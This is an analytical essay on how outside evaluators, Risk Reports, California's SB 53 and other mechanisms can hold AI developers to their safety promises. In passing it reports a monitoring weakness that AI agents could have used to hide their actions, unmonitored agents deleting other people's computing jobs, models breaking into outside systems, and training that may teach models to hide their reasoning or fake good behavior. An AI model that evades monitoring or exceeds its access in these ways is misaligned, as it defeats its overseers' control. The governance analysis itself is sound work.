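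Selection is harder to fix. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year, whereas METR is the only evaluator with Anthropic's highest level of access. Assigning evaluators at random requires several qualified candidates. Developers could pay into a common fund to train evaluators, then let an outside body assign them at random once there are enough.

Rechecking could start sooner, with a second team repeating a random sample of METR's tests without warning. This would work well for tests with a definite answer, such as whether a known jailbreak still succeeds, but less well for an overall estimate of catastrophic risk, because two teams can disagree without anyone being able to show which is wrong.

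OpenAI's repairs to its internal systems are a good candidate for such a check. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found several weaknesses in those systems, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported in October that the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

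### Ignorance, excessive caution and capture

The company will usually know more than an outsider. But an outsider who is much less biased can make some errors and still be the better judge, as in the release example, and access to the company's evidence can reduce those errors. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected AI to be speeding up Anthropic's research substantially. The team apparently changed their minds after spending weeks with internal data.

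Six people may still miss a great deal. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that the METR team will spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. He contrasts the team with the teams of resident examiners at large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison. A bigger team would help, but size alone isn't enough. In 2012, an American bank regulator had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, but they did not stop the London Whale's trades, partly because the bank left important information out of its reports to them.

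An outside judge may also be too cautious, because people would blame her for a disaster and hardly notice the benefits of a product she blocked. METR has not behaved this way so far, since it agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR was only advising, and might be stricter if it had a veto.

One compromise would be to let the judge delay a release by a month, with written reasons, after which the board would have to decide. In the earlier option-value example, waiting six months reduced the benefits from 10 to 8, so waiting a month would reduce them by about 0.33 if they shrink steadily. Releasing the dangerous model meant a net loss of 50. If a month is long enough to find out whether the model is dangerous, the delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.7 percent, so the judge could be wrong about most of the models she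 delayed and still do more good than harm.

Evaluators who work in a company's offices may also come to share its outlook. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors find it impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results give more reason for hope, because the same audit firms became more truthful when their terms changed. The old scheme already made plants change auditors after three years, and that had not been enough. A developer should therefore worry less about how long evaluators stay than about who can dismiss them. If Anthropic needed the Trust's consent to end METR's access, METR would risk less by publishing something the company disliked.

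## Explaining instead of complying: the UK governance code and Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's outside evaluators can criticize a decision but can't reverse it, so their influence depends on whether anyone acts on what they write. British stock market regulators have similarly relied on public explanations for more than thirty years.

In December 1992 a committee chaired by Sir Adrian Cadbury published a code of good practice for the boards of listed companies. Companies could depart from the code, but the London Stock Exchange required them to state in their annual reports whether they had followed it and to give reasons where they hadn't. The committee preferred this approach, now called "comply or explain", partly because it feared that boards would obey the letter of a law and ignore its spirit. The approach is a form of accountable discretion, in which people stay free to decide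 but must give reasons and face review. Here the reviewers are shareholders, who can sell their shares or vote against directors.

Marks & Spencer, a retailer, used this freedom in 2008 when it made its chief executive, Stuart Rose, chairman as well. The code advises against this because the chairman is supposed to supervise the chief executive. The company explained that it needed time to prepare a successor. Several large investors objected, and in July 2009 a proposal to appoint an independent chairman within a year received nearly two-fifths of the votes cast. It failed, but the company brought in a new chief executive in 2010.

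### How well British companies explain themselves

Most departures from the code get much less attention than that. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) followed 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies gave no reason for roughly one departure in six and often explained the others with stock phrases that any company could have used.

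MacNeil and Li (2006), in *Comply or Explain*, examined leading companies that repeatedly departed from the code. They concluded that investors tolerated departures while returns were good, and paid more attention to the share price than to the companies' reasons. They looked at only a few companies, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The investors' behavior is understandable, since they mostly want a governance code to protect their returns. But good returns are little evidence about the risk of a rare disaster that hasn't happened yet, which is the kind of risk an AI developer has to explain.

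The Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the code, complained about box-ticking in its annual review of January 2020. A year later, nearly thirty years after Cadbury, it published guidance on what an explanation should contain: the company's particular circumstances, a convincing reason, the steps it was taking against any added risk, and when it expected to comply.

Forcing every company to comply might have been worse, though. Arcot and Bruno found in *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (2007) that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code performed better than the rest, including those that followed it mechanically. This may be because well-run companies write better explanations, but the finding still gives investors a reason to read the explanations and not just count departures.

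### When having to give reasons improves a decision

Psychologists have studied whether people make better decisions when they expect to have to justify them. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research and found that the effect depends heavily on how people are held accountable. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves, and when they don't know what their audience believes. It also helps if the audience is well informed and cares more about how they decided than about a particular result.

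The timing matters because people defend positions they have already taken. In an experiment Tetlock published in 1983, students read evidence about a criminal case. Students who didn't expect to justify their verdicts gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Students who were told before reading that they would have to justify their verdicts avoided this mistake, but those who were told only afterward did not.

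People who know their audience's view tend to move towards it, which saves them the trouble of thinking. Judging people by results can also backfire, because someone whose first decision went badly may keep spending to try to rescue it. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw tested this in 1992 with an investment exercise like the one Staw had used in 1976. People who expected to be judged on how they decided put less additional money into their own failing choice.

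Accountability has drawbacks even when it makes people think harder. Tetlock and Richard Boettger found in 1989 that people who had to justify their predictions let irrelevant details influence them more. This is a reason to worry about very long reports. Most of this research used students in short experiments with little at stake, so it is a better guide to how to design a reporting duty than to how much good one would do.

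### What Anthropic promises to explain

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a duty to explain. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its released models and on internal models that pose significantly greater risks. The company must assess each main danger, rate the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also say whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, which serve the same purpose as Cadbury's code.

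If Anthropic makes a marginal-risk argument, it must also explain how the comparison with competitors affected its decision and what benefits it expects from continuing.

In each report, Anthropic must also describe notable changes in its safeguards since the last report, any missed safety goals, and its decisions to use risky models internally between reports. It must then assess whether those decisions still look reasonable. This is a good feature because staff who make such a decision know that someone will have to defend it months later. Karnofsky saw something similar after Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards. When colleagues wanted to relax a filter, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

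But Anthropic can release a model before it publicly explains the release. It publishes Risk Reports on a schedule separate from its releases, although it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that a duty to explain works best on people who have not yet made up their minds, so the analysis would probably help more if staff had to finish it before anyone set a launch date.

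Outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that an outside researcher could not meaningfully judge the conclusions from the public version. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete copy within a week of the board receiving the report, and the company asks them to publish their comments, including their view of the redactions, within 30 days.

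Karnofsky gives two reasons for setting the threshold so high. Anthropic would struggle to answer an unfair review, because it could not discuss the confidential evidence in public. Suitable reviewers are also scarce, partly because Anthropic's staff have many friends in the AI safety field and may donate to the nonprofits that could do the work. He admitted that the threshold should ideally be lower, but hoped that a late deadline would still push the company to practice early. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" in the meantime, and that it could have helped to create more reviewers by committing to work with them.

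### What the reports disclosed

In October 2025, before the duty took effect, Anthropic published a pilot report on misalignment risk (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), together with an internal review and one by METR. The report rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

METR (2026) then reviewed the section on automated research in the first official report, from February 2026. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found that Anthropic had not shown this. The company had relied on a small internal survey about how staff used the model, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's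 release, including METR's own tests.

British shareholders rarely get an analysis this careful. METR also had non-public material from an earlier review, in which Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report. METR's criticism therefore improved the explanation, but it came too late to affect the decision to release the model, which had been on sale since February.

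The August report contained many other embarrassing disclosures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the best-known case, in which contractors used Anthropic's models without the biological filters for eleven months. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, about 50,000 people were involved, and the cause was a label that marked their traffic as internal.

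Anthropic disclosed several other failures. It had repeatedly let the scoring system in training see models' private reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. This affected about 5 percent of training episodes for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. An employee had given unmonitored AI agents access to sensitive computers, and nobody noticed until an agent deleted other people's computing jobs. For several generations of models, Anthropic had also misconfigured the filters meant to exclude transcripts of AI systems faking good behavior, and so had trained models on them.

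Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also concluded that one "very low" rating from February should have been "low". Mowshowitz had been skeptical of these reports but changed his mind because the company had volunteered a lot of information it could have withheld. But he thought its arguments for low risk were weaker than he had expected, and he leaned towards "medium".

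Anyone can check whether a British company has separated the jobs of chairman and chief executive. But if a reader thinks a risk that Anthropic rates "low" should be "medium", nobody can settle the disagreement, because the ratings have no strict definitions. Anthropic could partly fix this by attaching a range of probabilities, even a wide one, to each rating.

Readers also can't see everything. Anthropic removed an entire appendix from the public version of the February report. In an April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had cut passages that could help people misuse the model or reveal commercial secrets. An internal team saw the full text, and the company asked its reviewers whether the cuts were appropriate. Since July it has had to disclose each redaction in a Risk Report. That month it also narrowed its promise to share the completely unredacted report, from all staff with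 normal clearance to at least 200 employees. Other staff get a lightly redacted version.

### Who can act on a bad explanation

A shareholder who dislikes an explanation can vote against the board, but most readers of a Risk Report have no such power. Customers could leave, but much of the report concerns harm to other people, and customers may care more about how well the model works. If Anthropic's share offering goes ahead, the company will gain many new shareholders, who would profit from a launch while other people bore much of the risk. MacNeil and Li's findings give little reason to expect these investors to read a safety explanation closely in a year of rising revenue.

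Employees are a better audience because they understand the subject and the company needs them. They can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. However, a badly argued report may not breach the policy. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but it doesn't judge the substance, so a poor report could pass if it was published on time with the required approvals.

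The Trust has the most useful powers because it can elect directors and demand an outside review. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report and thinks it should request one next time. METR and SecureBio agreed to review parts of the report anyway.

In a follow-up letter about three incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' systems, Rep. Casar's office and other members of Congress called the company's refusal to provide information "deeply concerning". They asked for a complete timeline and METR's full findings. The letter was not about the Risk Reports, but it shows how much legislators still depend on what a company chooses to tell them, even though they can write laws.

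### Goals that the company grades itself

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals with target dates. The company calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and says they are not hard commitments. It grades its own progress and promises to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it.

Outsiders may learn the least from the goals that are easiest to grade. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had achieved two such goals, launching a set of ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on how its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Outsiders can accept that it did both and still not know whether anyone is safer. Anthropic did replace the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects. Williams and Freund suggest that it could also commit to minimum staffing or spending on its goals, which an auditor could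 check.

One goal in the Roadmap of 19 October 2026 works almost exactly like comply or explain. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company aims to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 or explain why it chose not to. The Financial Reporting Council's guidance would be a reasonable test of any such explanation. "We need more time" would fail unless Anthropic also said what had caused the delay and when it expected to finish.

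### Candor and consequences

Karnofsky expects Risk Reports to be more honest because they only have to describe the risk, and a bad finding no longer forces Anthropic to stop. The August report supports his view, since Anthropic raised its risk rating and admitted to a long list of mistakes.

The objection is that the admission need not lead to any action. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly, and Anthropic concluded that its work still passed a cost-benefit test. It did plan to keep a stronger model, Model 2, for internal use, but possibly for reasons other than risk, such as the model's specialized purpose. If a company released a model despite reporting that the risk was unacceptable, Williams and Freund doubt that the report would alarm people as much as a pause would. Anthropic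 has not yet rated the risk that high in any report.

A simple calculation shows how far both sides can be right. Let *c* be what a company loses by admitting a bad finding, *q* the chance that outsiders discover the truth if it doesn't, and *D* the damage it then suffers. It does better to admit the finding only if

*c* < *qD*.

Suppose *D* is 20 and *q* is one quarter, so that *qD* is 5. The company will hide the finding if admitting it leads to a pause that costs 10, but will admit it if the result is only a month's delay that costs 3. It is therefore unnecessary to remove every consequence, because the company still has a reason to be honest when the consequence is modest.

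If outside evaluators working inside the company raise *q* to three quarters, *qD* is 15, and the company is better off admitting the finding even when a pause follows. The kind of access METR now has could therefore allow Anthropic to attach heavier consequences to its reports without making them less honest.

In the formula, hiding a finding is a deliberate choice, but Karnofsky described pressure on people who were trying to be fair. Someone who has sincerely convinced herself that a low rating is right doesn't expect to be exposed, so a larger *D* won't change her mind. An outside reviewer might, if the reviewer sees the draft before the company has acted on it. Anthropic could start with a small fixed consequence. Whenever a risk rating rises, it would not release a more capable model until an outside reviewer had published an opinion on the reasons.

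## What can hold a company to its own promise

A rule against releasing a stronger model until an outside reviewer has commented would achieve little if the company could delete the rule the week before launch. How firmly a promise binds a company depends partly on who can punish a breach, how severely, and whether the company can rewrite the promise first. Industries that police themselves usually do badly on all three, as the American chemical industry did.

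### The chemical industry's "velvet glove"

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans who viewed chemical companies favorably fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt. It listed more than a hundred management practices but let each company choose its own targets. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

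King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the program using emissions reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. The companies that joined started out dirtier than their peers and then improved more slowly than non-members.

The second finding is less certain than the first. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their early emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier at the start. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted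 pollution by 15.9 percent, after allowing for the kind of company that chose to join. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase is equivalent to nearly four years of reductions.

King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen", because outsiders could no longer easily tell careful companies from careless ones. AI safety frameworks could have the same effect now that a dozen companies have published one.

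The program's record on accidents looks better. Members' plants seem to have had fewer accidents than comparable plants, perhaps because an explosion costs the company money and people nearby notice it. A company can emit slightly more of a toxic chemical without losing money or being noticed.

From 2005, members had to get a certificate from an outside auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed small effects. One likely reason for the contrast with Gujarat is that the auditors there measured pollution for a regulator that could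 cut off a factory's electricity, while the chemical auditors certified management systems.

The nuclear industry's self-policing body twice showed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could then inspect. In one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Effective self-regulation programs generally rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

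### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 allows AI frameworks to be enforced from outside the company. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and what protections follow from its tests, but the developer chooses the thresholds and protections. The California Legislature's analysis called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

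A developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident, or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, not a victim, a competitor or a campaign group.

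The law counts a developer as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to the California Department of Technology. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is therefore less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. If releasing a model a month early were worth $100 million to it, the attorney general would have to prove more than a hundred violations to make that unprofitable.

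A small fine can discourage a breach that the company expects outsiders to discover, because the fine is not the only deterrent. The company's lawyers have stronger grounds to object to a launch that would break the law than to one that would only break a promise in a blog post. The attorney general might also uncover embarrassing documents.

The attorney general has to learn of a breach before acting on it, and most of the evidence is inside the company, so SB 53 protects certain whistleblowers. From January 2027, the attorney general must also send the legislature and governor an anonymized yearly summary of whistleblower reports, according to LexBlog.

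An early dispute showed how much depends on the wording of a framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that because OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not put in place. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant the requirement for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. OpenAI may well have meant that, but if courts always accept a developer's reading of its own unclear wording, developers will have a reason to write vaguely.

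A company can also change its framework before breaking it. SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change within 30 days (Clifford Chance, 2025) but does not appear to require any notice beforehand. A developer could presumably remove a safeguard from its framework, release the model the next day and explain the change a month later. The attorney general could challenge a misleading explanation but would struggle to punish the developer for breaking a rule it had already removed. California could close much of this gap by requiring developers to publish any change that weakens a framework 30 days before it takes effect. Changes that strengthen a framework could still take effect at once.

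### Why enforceable promises may be modest

As with exchange-rate promises, heavier penalties can lead developers to promise less, because they write their own frameworks. Suppose a company can promise an ambitious security target, which would bring it goodwill and recruits worth 4 but which it has a one-in-two chance of missing. It could instead promise a modest target worth 2, which it has a one-in-twenty chance of missing. If it pays a penalty *F* for missing its target, it prefers the modest one when

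2 − 0.05*F* > 4 − 0.5*F*, that is, when *F* is above about 4.4.

With no penalty, the company promises the ambitious target and misses it half the time. A penalty of 6 leads it to promise the modest target instead, which it nearly always meets. Compliance would then improve even if the public was less safe, since engineers who aim for an ambitious target and miss it may still achieve more than those who meet a modest one.

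A company can also keep its ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces. Anthropic calls the RSP a "voluntary framework" and uses separate documents for legal duties that exceed or differ from it. It gives the reasonable explanation that the RSP uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, while laws such as SB 53 have their own definitions. But the attorney general may then be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the RSP. OpenAI published its separate governance framework for California and European law three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

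Lawmakers could set a minimum that every framework must meet and leave anything above it voluntary. Companies could still announce ambitious goals without risking a fine if they fall short, but they could not meet their legal duty with an empty promise.

### Other laws and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. An Illinois law adds audits, which should make breaches easier to find.

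The European Union has much stronger powers than California. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's cap for one violation. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. A company can't change its duties under the EU's AI Act by revising its own safety framework.

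President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. It most resembles Responsible Care in its early years, except that the White House can reward or punish these companies in other ways. It is hard to predict whether the White House would do so over a safety promise.

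A large customer can weaken a company's promises as well as support them. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the US military's use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government placed it on a national security blacklist, as Dawn (2026) reports. Reuters later found signs that the dispute was easing.

### Shareholders, staff and money held by others

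Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. This duty mainly protects directors who want to give up profit for safety. Under Delaware law, members of the public can't sue to enforce the balance, but shareholders can if together they own at least 2 percent of the company or, once it has listed, shares worth at least $2 million. A foundation worried about safety could afford $2 million in shares, but it would probably lose the suit, because courts normally accept any informed and disinterested decision by directors that a sensible person might have made.

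Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, so it now also answers to shareholders who can sue if it misleads them. This gives the company a strong reason to be truthful about its risks, as with its announcement about automated research, but much less reason to hold a model back. A company that sincerely promised to pause and later changed its mind has not necessarily misled anyone, and shareholders who gained from the launch would have no losses to sue over. Before the listing, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian article that draws on CNBC. Those warnings make it harder for shareholders to complain when the company slows down, but they don't oblige it to do so.

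So far, investors have not penalized caution. The company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on 30 November, when Amodei announced new safety measures that included a training delay, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI*, Parekh's (2026) newsletter post on Amodei's plans. They traded at $98.85, compared with an offering price of $83. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else.

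Employees can quit over a broken promise, which punishes the company faster than any court could. Amodei says he also uses recruitment to put pressure on rivals. When candidates join his company because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and the tactic works only for practices that recruits can see and care about. An employee who owns valuable shares may also hesitate to resign over a promise that most colleagues have forgotten.

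A company could bind itself more tightly by depositing money with a trustee and forfeiting it if it broke a promise. Breaking the promise would still be profitable unless the expected loss exceeded the gain. If an early release is worth $300 million and the trustee would discover three-quarters of breaches, the deposit has to exceed $400 million. The trustee also needs something simple to check, such as whether an outside evaluator had finished testing before release, because it could not easily decide whether the remaining risk was "low". An ordinary contract can work similarly, for example by letting a cloud provider cancel a deal if a developer skips a test. But the two parties can usually agree to change a contract, and both may want the launch. A deposit could avoid this problem if its terms named an outside beneficiary and barred amendments before a fixed date.

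Liability insurance would give an insurer a reason to inspect the company's safeguards and charge more if they were poor. It would help least with the worst risks. If a catastrophe caused $50 billion in damage and the policy paid at most $1 billion, the insurer would bear only a fiftieth of the loss and would base the premium on that share.

| Source of commitment power | Who can punish a breach | Main penalty | How the company can escape first |
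|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | Trade association | Expulsion | Choose easier targets |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Rewrite the framework |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Up to 3 percent of revenue or €15 million, and withdrawal of the model | Cannot change the legal duties |
| White House accord | Nobody under the accord itself | Embarrassment | Leave it |
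| Public benefit status | Shareholders with a large enough stake | A court order | Shareholders vote to end the status |
| Deposit with a trustee | The trustee | Loss of the deposit | Wait until the terms expire |

### Amodei's proposal for a law

Amodei has asked Congress to supply the enforcement that voluntary policies lack. In June 2026 he wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on measures such as transparency laws because little else seemed politically possible, and that these measures were "not enough". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported at the time that he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous deployments.

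According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), his essay of 30 November proposes requiring companies to assess risks before they train advanced models or use them internally. Independent testers would examine new models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and developers would have to meet set safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

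The most unusual part is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. After training a powerful new model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. An agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, with an exception for safety research.

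Suppose the next model would take *W* days to build with the company's existing models, and the new model speeds up the work *s* times. Without a waiting period the job takes *W*/*s* days. With a wait of *w* days, the company uses its older models in the meantime, and the job takes

*w* + (*W* − *w*)/*s* days.

The rule therefore adds *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. If *W* is 360 and the new model doubles the pace, a 90-day wait lengthens the job from 180 days to 225. If the new model makes the work ten times as fast, the same wait lengthens it from 36 days to 117. The wait slows a company fairly little while AI helps moderately, but slows it sharply if progress starts to accelerate rapidly. It also limits any company to about four rounds a year in which each new model helps build the next. With a 14-day wait, the limit would be 26.

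### Objections to the proposal

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that everything would depend on a regulator whose own motives nobody had checked. This concern is serious if the regulator can block a model, since the White House seems to have pressed the FDA to approve two cosmetic dyes in the 1980s. It is weaker for a waiting period that Congress fixes by law, because the official has little to decide beyond whether the time has passed. The power to extend the wait would need more protection, such as a duty to publish reasons.

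Le Pogam also thinks that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and keep out newcomers. Audits and risk assessments do cost a small company proportionately more. But if the speed limit covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, it would mainly slow the leaders, and a newcomer could catch up while they waited.

This creates a problem when the company catching up is in a country without the rule. Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the example with a doubled pace, each generation takes 45 days longer, so a six-month lead would disappear after about four generations if Chinese developers maintained their speed. With a tenfold acceleration, it would disappear after just over two. The wait would thus reduce an American lead most when the wait was most needed, which is probably why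 Amodei also wants coordination with China and continued limits on chip exports.

Other critics think the plan is too weak. Rep. Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, and some safety experts told Common Dreams that Amodei's rules would not stop the most dangerous advances. Ninety days may be too short to understand a new model, since METR's review of Anthropic's July models took longer than that to appear.

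Some researchers doubted the danger was real. In June, Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech as saying the big companies were jumping on a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's later figures and METR's independent estimate make the acceleration harder to dismiss, though neither proves it will run away.

The proposal also has to become law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve its chances, but Trump could veto it, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out. In the meantime Anthropic could write its 14-day rule into the framework it publishes under SB 53. California's attorney general could then fine the company for breaking the rule, at least until Anthropic rewrote it.

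## What revised promises and voluntary delays reveal

Outsiders may learn something about a company from a promise it makes, even if nobody can enforce it, and from the company's decision to weaken that promise. How much they learn depends on whether a company with different intentions would have done the same.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

Michael Spence studied costly signals in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Suppose employers can't tell able workers from less able ones, and a degree teaches nothing useful. Employers pay graduates 2 and everyone else 1. If a degree takes effort worth 0.5 to an able student and 1.5 to a less able one, only able students will get one, so employers can rely on it as a sign of ability. If it took effort worth 0.5 to everyone, everyone would get one and employers would learn nothing. A signal therefore has to be harder to send for people who lack the quality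 it indicates.

Statements can also be informative when the speaker gives up nothing by making them. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such "cheap talk" usually conveys less as the two sides' interests diverge. In the release example, suppose a regulator sets the terms of release after the company describes test results that only the company can see. The right choice, θ, lies between −3 and 3, and the company wants θ + *b*.

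If *b* = 1, the company can credibly report whether θ is below −2. The regulator then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is −2.5 if θ is below −2 and 0.5 if it is above. A company with θ = −2 wants the regulator to choose −1, which is equally far from both, so companies on either side of the cutoff have no reason to lie. In general, the cutoff is −2*b*. If *b* = 2, the cutoff would be −4, which is outside the range of θ, so the regulator learns nothing from the company's report.

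A promise to pause at a capability threshold costs a company little if it expects never to reach the threshold. Suppose a pause would cost either of two companies 100 in lost business. The first cares little about harm and sees a 5 percent chance of reaching the threshold, so its expected loss from the promise is 5. The second values preventing the harm at 80, so its net loss from a pause would be only 20. But it sees a 50 percent chance of reaching the threshold, so its expected loss is 10. If the promise brings 8 in goodwill, only the first company will make it. An outsider who treats a strict promise as a sign of concern would then trust the company that cares less about harm.

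The first company could also plan to drop the promise when it became hard to keep, which would make it even easier to make. Karnofsky expected in February 2026 that companies with little interest in reducing risk would do this. Anthropic's original promise took more effort, because the company built and ran filters against dangerous biological content without knowing whether its models were dangerous. That work is better evidence of the company's concern than the promise itself.

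### What an outsider should believe after a loosening

Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to expect, or not to expect, that it will cross a threshold soon. It would loosen its promise with probability 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Out of 100 such companies, 50 expect to cross soon and 30 of those loosen their promises. Of the other 50, only 10 do. So 30 of the 40 companies that loosen expect to cross soon, and after seeing a loosening the outsider should believe this with probability

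(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

Keeping the promise is also informative. Of the 60 companies that keep theirs, 20 expect to cross soon, so the outsider's estimate should fall to one third.

How much the outsider should update depends on how often companies loosen promises for other reasons. If a company that did not expect to cross soon would loosen its promise with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2, the outsider should raise their estimate that the company expects to cross soon only from 50 percent to about 55 percent.

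### Why Anthropic might have dropped its promise to pause

| Possible reason | What would support it | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic thought the risk was lower | Falling risk ratings | It raised its rating of misalignment risk in August |
| It expected to reach the thresholds soon | Internal forecasts, then a crossing | Leaders saw a reasonable chance within two years, and the company announced a crossing in November |
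| It had lost hope of regulation | A change soon after a political defeat | Karnofsky said this was not a recent realization |
| Competition had become stronger | New terms that depend on competitors | The new policy has such terms |
| The promise was badly written | Complaints from staff before it became expensive | Karnofsky began pushing for a rewrite in February 2025 |

A lower estimate of risk is the least convincing of these explanations. In February, Karnofsky did not think that current systems posed a high catastrophic risk, but he didn't say Anthropic had become less worried. By August the company was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, its stronger internal model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, as Axios reported.

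Loss of hope in regulation is harder to dismiss as an explanation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei recalling an attempt in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI without passing a federal law to replace their rules. Karnofsky said the disappointment was old, which makes it an unlikely trigger, but a company can take a long time to act on a disappointment. He also thought that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by one of the leaders as an opportunity, which supports the explanation based on competition.

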